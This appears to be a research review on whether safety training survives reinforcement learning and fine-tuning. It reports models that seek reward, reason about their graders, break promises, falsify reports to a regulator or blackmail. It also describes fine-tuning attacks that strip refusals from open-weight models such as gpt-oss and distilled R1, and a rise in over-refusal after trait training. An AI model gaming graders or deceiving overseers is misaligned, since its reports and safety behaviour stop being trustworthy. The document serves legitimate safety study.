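The late checkpoint had both the highest and the lowest rates of broken promises. It might have scored very well on a safety test that was obviously about honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

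Højmark and colleagues found that the trend was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and found no such effect. This could be because Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably far smaller than o3's, or because Olmo had already been through SFT and preference training that included safety data.

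The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so they show what capability training can do by itself, not how the released o3 behaves. Metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a model is in, became more common during the o3 run. Reasoning about rewards also increased when OpenAI gave more capability training to models that had already had safety training, so the order of training may matter too. The company hasn't studied these models in depth.

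### Why some traits spread

Researchers have started to borrow equations from population genetics to predict which behaviors reinforcement learning will make more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two measurements, how common a behavior is after SFT and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In the simplest form:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g$$

$L$ is the log-odds of the behavior, $g$ is its reward advantage in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. A related equation, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The equation for behaviors also predicted whether a misbehavior would spread or die out under different rewards, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning.

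This suggests a limit to what safety training before reinforcement learning can achieve. Suppose the reward favors a misbehavior enough to add 0.01 to its log-odds at every step. Making the misbehavior ten times rarer beforehand delays its return by about 230 steps, and making it a hundred times rarer delays it by about 460. More safety data can therefore lengthen the delay, but each further tenfold reduction adds only another 230 steps. If the reward doesn't depend on the misbehavior at all, $g$ is zero and the behavior stays as rare as SFT left it. The misbehavior may also not return if it becomes so rare that the model never tries it, because then it is never rewarded.

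The Olmo 3 results fit the idea that the starting point matters, and Google has similar evidence. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) attribute many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to SFT. Removing the examples that seem responsible for an unwanted property often doesn't get rid of it. For some small sets of prompts, a tendency to blackmail disappeared when a different model wrote the example answers, but not when the prompts were deleted. A habit that one model picks up in reinforcement learning could therefore pass to its successor through SFT data that looks harmless.

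A trait can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small simulated policy on a reward for the quality of its actions, and gave some actions an unrelated trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones. So if breaking promises helps a model finish coding tasks, rewarding finished tasks could make it less honest, even though no one intended to reward dishonesty.

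Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduced a broader mathematical framework for these pressures. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

An example using the equation above helps show why. A trick that works in only one environment might start at odds of 1 to 100 against ordinary attempts, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards might start at 1 to 10,000. This example assumes that the whole training run adds 10 to the log-odds of anything rewarded throughout.

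| Training | Final odds of a narrow trick | Final odds of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 220 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Ten environments, same total compute | 1 to 37 | 2.2 to 1 |

With ten environments, each trick gets a tenth of the training, while the general strategy benefits from all of it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another model, in which reward-seeking wins if there is enough variety, however unlikely it was at the start. Both models are simplified. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the diversity of o3's training, so their trend fits the prediction but doesn't test it.

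The prediction is awkward for developers, who usually add variety to make good behavior generalize. But the same arithmetic applies to any general habit, so honesty would spread in the same way if every environment rewarded it.

### Rewarding beneficial behavior

OpenAI's June 2026 study of beneficial traits comes closest to testing this. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for beneficial behavior. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, but only on standard data.

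A language model wrote the special conversations from descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 subject areas. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The change requires installing new firmware while most of the robots are working. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change. Each conversation came with its own criteria for scoring the answer.

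The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 tests developed separately from the training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests. The tests covered medical advice, deception and cheating on code, among other things. Sixteen of them used data from real users, and the model beat the baseline on 14 of those, with a smaller average gain of 3.6 points.

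Jagadeesh and colleagues did two further runs to check whether the model had improved only because its training covered the same subjects as the tests. In one, they removed all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health and mental health tests. In the other, they used only health conversations, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.14 to 0.40, even though the added conversations contained no coding.

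A third run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while the original rewards had improved results on seven. The amount of data and compute was the same, so the benefit came from what the training rewarded.

This complicates Thomas Larsen's view that a separate block of ethics training does little when the rest of training is done without regard to ethics. Here, a block making up 5% of the mix changed how the model behaved on code, even though the other 95% stayed the same. However, the block ran alongside capability training, not after it. Larsen's point about long tasks also remains largely open, since the special data consisted of conversations.

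The study also doesn't show that a larger share would work better, because Jagadeesh and colleagues tried only 5%. Their error bars reflect differences between test samples, not between training runs. The model also gained 7 points on a software engineering test. That is a surprisingly large gain from conversations about honesty and caution, and chance differences between runs might explain part of it.

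Some of the improvement came with extra caution, as the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they looked only at prompts that neither model refused.

### Persistence under pressure

To test prompt robustness, Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. The baseline model's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model with trait training fell less, from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to play a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so trait training hadn't made the model ignore instructions in general. This role-play is a milder attack than an automated search for jailbreaks.

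They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the misbehavior spread to other subjects. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have made the behavior just as durable. If so, capability training can entrench good behavior without any increase in the share of training spent on safety.

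Reward-seeking could also explain some of the gains. A model that has learned to look for what a grader rewards would do well on the trait conversations and on many alignment tests. The results on data from real users make it less likely that the model was only recognizing artificial tests, but they don't rule out a model that expects to be graded everywhere. The persistence tests didn't change what the model believed about its grader, and Højmark and colleagues published their method a month later.

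Some evidence suggests that this problem affects safety training in practice. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a method, based on deliberative alignment, for training models not to secretly pursue their own goals. According to Højmark and colleagues, that training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They worry that such a model learns only what its graders reward in particular settings. If so, more safety training would teach it what graders reward in more settings, but its behavior elsewhere would still depend on whether it expected to be checked.

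## Fine-tuning durability of open-weight reasoning models

Open-weight reasoning models offer the most direct test of whether long post-training makes safe behavior last. They received far more post-training than earlier chat models did, and outsiders can fine-tune them and measure how often they still refuse harmful requests.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. The useful comparison is how much safety different models keep after similar fine-tuning.

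The rival explanations predict different results. If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code dilutes safety training, a reasoning model should lose its refusals sooner during fine-tuning than an ordinary chat model. If a long run of reinforcement learning entrenches a model's existing behavior, the reasoning model should keep them longer. If the newest training overrides what came before, the amount of earlier post-training should hardly matter.

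### TamperBench across model families

The attacks that Hossain and colleagues ran for TamperBench raised the harmfulness scores of all 21 models above 0.74 out of 1, even with a limit on how much general knowledge a model could lose. The limit matters because a damaged model may agree to every request but give useless answers. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B answered only 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, down from 59%.

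The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defenses had very similar scores after the attacks. Their worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90, and their averages across the malicious attacks were between 0.82 and 0.85. But they didn't all start out equally safe. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, so it had little safety to lose.

For several models, Hossain and colleagues attacked both the base version and the post-trained one. If some of the safety from post-training survives the attack, the post-trained version should end up less harmful. This was true of Qwen3 4B, whose post-trained version had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version, and a worst score of 0.85, compared with 0.89. For Llama 3, the post-trained version ended up more harmful. The table gives averages from a second automatic judge, whose scores were lower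 overall but followed the same pattern.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

A lower score doesn't have to mean more refusals, because the score also depends on the quality of the harmful answers:

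$$H = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of requests the model refuses, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing its answers are, from 1 to 5. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 4B refused 15% of requests and its base version 9%. The post-trained model's answers were also slightly less specific (4.60 compared with 4.76) and less convincing (4.51 compared with 4.65). With these averages, the formula gives 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model, matching the main results. If the post-trained model had refused only 9% of requests, it would have scored 0.81, so refusals explain about 60% of the gap and weaker answers explain the rest. For Qwen3 8B, the refusal rates were nearly equal (11% and 10%), and most of the small gap came from weaker answers.

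After the attacks, both versions of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of requests, and the post-trained one gave slightly better harmful answers. Post-training had taught it to follow instructions well, and it kept that skill after the attacks removed most of its refusals.

The Qwen3 result suggests that some refusals can survive a determined attack, but it is little evidence about whether the amount of post-training matters, because each size has only two versions and they differ in everything that happened after pretraining. Hossain and colleagues describe the Llama models as having substantial safety training and the details for Qwen as unknown, so Llama, the family with the better-documented safety training, kept no advantage.

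The base version of Qwen3 is also an imperfect baseline. The researchers read ten of its answers to harmful requests before any attack, and four were refusals. Of the post-trained model's ten answers, five were refusals and five were incoherent, which makes its lower scores harder to interpret.

Larger models were no more durable than smaller ones in the preliminary tests. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3 8B 0.81 under one attack, and 0.88 and 0.89 under another. In a test of Llama 3, an attack brought the 70B model to 0.93 and the 8B model to 0.83. Larger models write better answers, which can raise their scores even if their refusals are no weaker. Likewise, a very small model can look durable because its answers are worse. The base versions of Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B refused about equally often, but the smaller model scored 0.76 and the larger one 0.84.

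### Reasoning models and their chat counterparts

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared three chat models with three reasoning models from the same families. All six got the same further training, on data that was 2% harmful. The table shows how often they refused harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After | Share of refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
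| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 99.4% | 24.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 81.2% | 34.8% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.4% | 24.9% | 25% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 45.4% | 21.7% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 63% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 39.3% | 28.8% | 73% |

The reasoning models kept a larger share of their refusals in all three pairs, but only the Qwen3 one refused more often than its counterpart after fine-tuning. The share is misleading for models that refused less often to begin with. If 20% of responses would count as refusals regardless of training, perhaps because the model misunderstands the request, then the two Llama-based models kept about the same share (6% and 7%) of their refusals above that level. The Qwen3 pair still differed, at 6% and 24%.

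Only the Qwen3 pair, therefore, shows much sign of extra durability. The thinking model also kept more of its refusals when Halloran edited the weights directly instead of training them, refusing 70.6% of requests compared with 38.7% for the chat model. This is a real difference, but it comes from one pair of small models. The Qwen2.5 comparison may be less fair than the others, because Halloran's model list gives the name of the base version.

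High initial refusal rates didn't protect the other models. The two that started above 98% lost about three quarters of their refusals, while Qwen2.5 14B started at 80.5% and kept most of its own. By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes some experiments, suggests that models with stronger initial safety may keep more refusals. This comes from fine-tuning small models on harmless data, and the test is too small to settle much.

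Refusal rates also don't measure how the attack changes a model's abilities. Halloran measured how well the models could help with cyberattacks or attack other language models. In six of nine comparisons, the reasoning models became worse at these tasks after the further training, even though they refused less.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the most heavily trained model in this evidence. It had been through OpenAI's latest safety training and extensive reinforcement learning across many subjects. Before releasing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with them.

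Wallace and colleagues used further reinforcement learning to make a helpful-only version of the released model. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The released model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. After OpenAI also trained the helpful-only version on biology, it beat the human experts' score on that test, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

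This is strong evidence against the hope that heavy post-training makes refusals hard to remove. But it doesn't measure durability very precisely, because OpenAI didn't publish how little training would have been enough to remove refusals. OpenAI used its own training system and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars of computing. It also didn't attack a version of gpt-oss with less safety training, so we can't tell whether the existing safety training made the attack any harder.

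OpenAI mainly asked whether the altered model would be dangerous. It concluded that the model was less capable overall than o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity. This finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methodology and published an account in October 2025. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. One of the six that METR considered urgent was to report refusal rates before and after the training, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by including results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

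METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, on clear criteria for calling a model high-risk, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them.

METR's review adds some confidence in the capability tests, but its scope was narrow. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. None of the urgent recommendations was to measure the smallest amount of training that would remove the model's refusals. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

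An outside test suggests that very little fine-tuning data may be enough to weaken safety training, at least in the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft (2026) trained the model on a single prompt about fake news, and it became more compliant with harmful requests in every category of SORRY-Bench. According to TechInformed, one prompt was enough to change the safety behavior of all 15 models Microsoft tested, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and models from the Llama and Qwen families. One prompt can still involve a lot of training, but gpt-oss-20b didn't need separate training on each category to become more compliant in it.

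### DeepSeek-R1 and newer models

In February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran one of the first such tests on a reasoning model. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro through the developers' fine-tuning services. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost every harmful request. Afterward, they refused very few and had harmfulness scores above 80%.

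The study tested the full R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, only against prompt attacks, though people often cite the fine-tuning result as one about R1. The imitation model did no better than the three chat models, so its reasoning training gave it no visible protection. Murphy and colleagues also looked for requests that the model might keep refusing and found none. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, it answered every request at least seven times.

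One version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and the answers were much worse. This attack would have looked like the most successful one if judged only by an automatic score.

Tests of the strongest open-weight models from 2026 have mostly not measured whether their safety training survives fine-tuning. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, measured the cybersecurity capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may have little safety training to test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, so fine-tuning would have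 no refusals to remove in these areas.

### Why released models are hard to compare

The biggest obstacle is that developers disclose too little about their safety data, so we can't tell whether a fragile model had little safety training or a lot that didn't last. Casper and colleagues similarly complain that model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed by filtering.

The amount of post-training a reasoning model received is a poor measure of how much safety training it received, because most of the reinforcement learning was for capability. If the model quickly stops refusing harmful requests when fine-tuned, the cause could be too few safety examples, the capability training that followed them, or something else.

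Differences in size and starting model add to the problem. For example, DeepSeek built the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on a Llama model that had already been through Meta's safety training, but the 8-billion-parameter one on a base model. This probably helps explain why the larger model refused almost every request in FAR.AI's test before fine-tuning, while the smaller one refused only 45.4% of requests in Halloran's.

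Results for reasoning models also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Fool's Gold* (2026) points out that durability tests rarely report this setting, although it measurably changes the outcome. Two studies of the same model could therefore get different results even if both were done correctly.

### A cleaner comparison

A better test would use checkpoints from one open recipe, so that the models share a base and the safety data is public. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) partly follows this design. It varies the number of harmful examples from 5 to 100, with three runs at each number, on six released models. These include Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 8B Tülu 3 model after preference training, which started from the same pretrained Llama. The two models share their size and pretraining, but only Tülu 3's safety data is public.

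Olmo 3 allows closer comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes which of the 7-billion-weight checkpoints were trained from which others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a 32-billion-weight model, Olmo 3.1 Think, that differs from Olmo 3 Think only in having had more reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoints | What changes | What they share |
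|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, before and after reinforcement learning | About 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts | Size, base, SFT and preference data |
| Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | Further reinforcement learning | Size, base, SFT and preference data |
| Think and Instruct, 7B, after SFT | About 2.2 million more examples, without reasoning | Size, base and Think's SFT data |

The first two pairs would show whether capability training weakens or entrenches refusals. Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly after SFT, skipping preference training, and a similar run could show whether preference training affects durability. The Instruct comparison involves about 110,000 additional safety examples, but too much else differs to isolate their effect. Latif and colleagues measured the safety of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints as released, which provides a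 baseline for each.

None of these pairs varies only the amount of safety data. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to repeat Olmo 3's SFT with, say, 0, 10,000, 90,000 and 250,000 safety examples, keeping all other data the same, then put each version through the same preference training and reinforcement learning. After every stage, they would run the durability test proposed earlier, with reasoning on and off, and discard attacks that damage the model's abilities.

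SFT for one 7-billion-weight version would be fairly cheap, at about $3,500 for 45 billion tokens. That covers about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or roughly 1,800 hours at $2 an hour on one Nvidia H100 running at 30% of its peak speed. Reinforcement learning and repeated runs would add to the cost.

If safety training took proportionally more training to undo in the versions with more safety data, even after reinforcement learning, that would be the best evidence yet that safety training is shallow because there is too little of it. If the advantage appeared after SFT and then disappeared, the later capability training would be the more likely cause. If all the versions that had learned to refuse stopped refusing after about the same number of examples, adding more data of this kind would be a poor way to make safety last.
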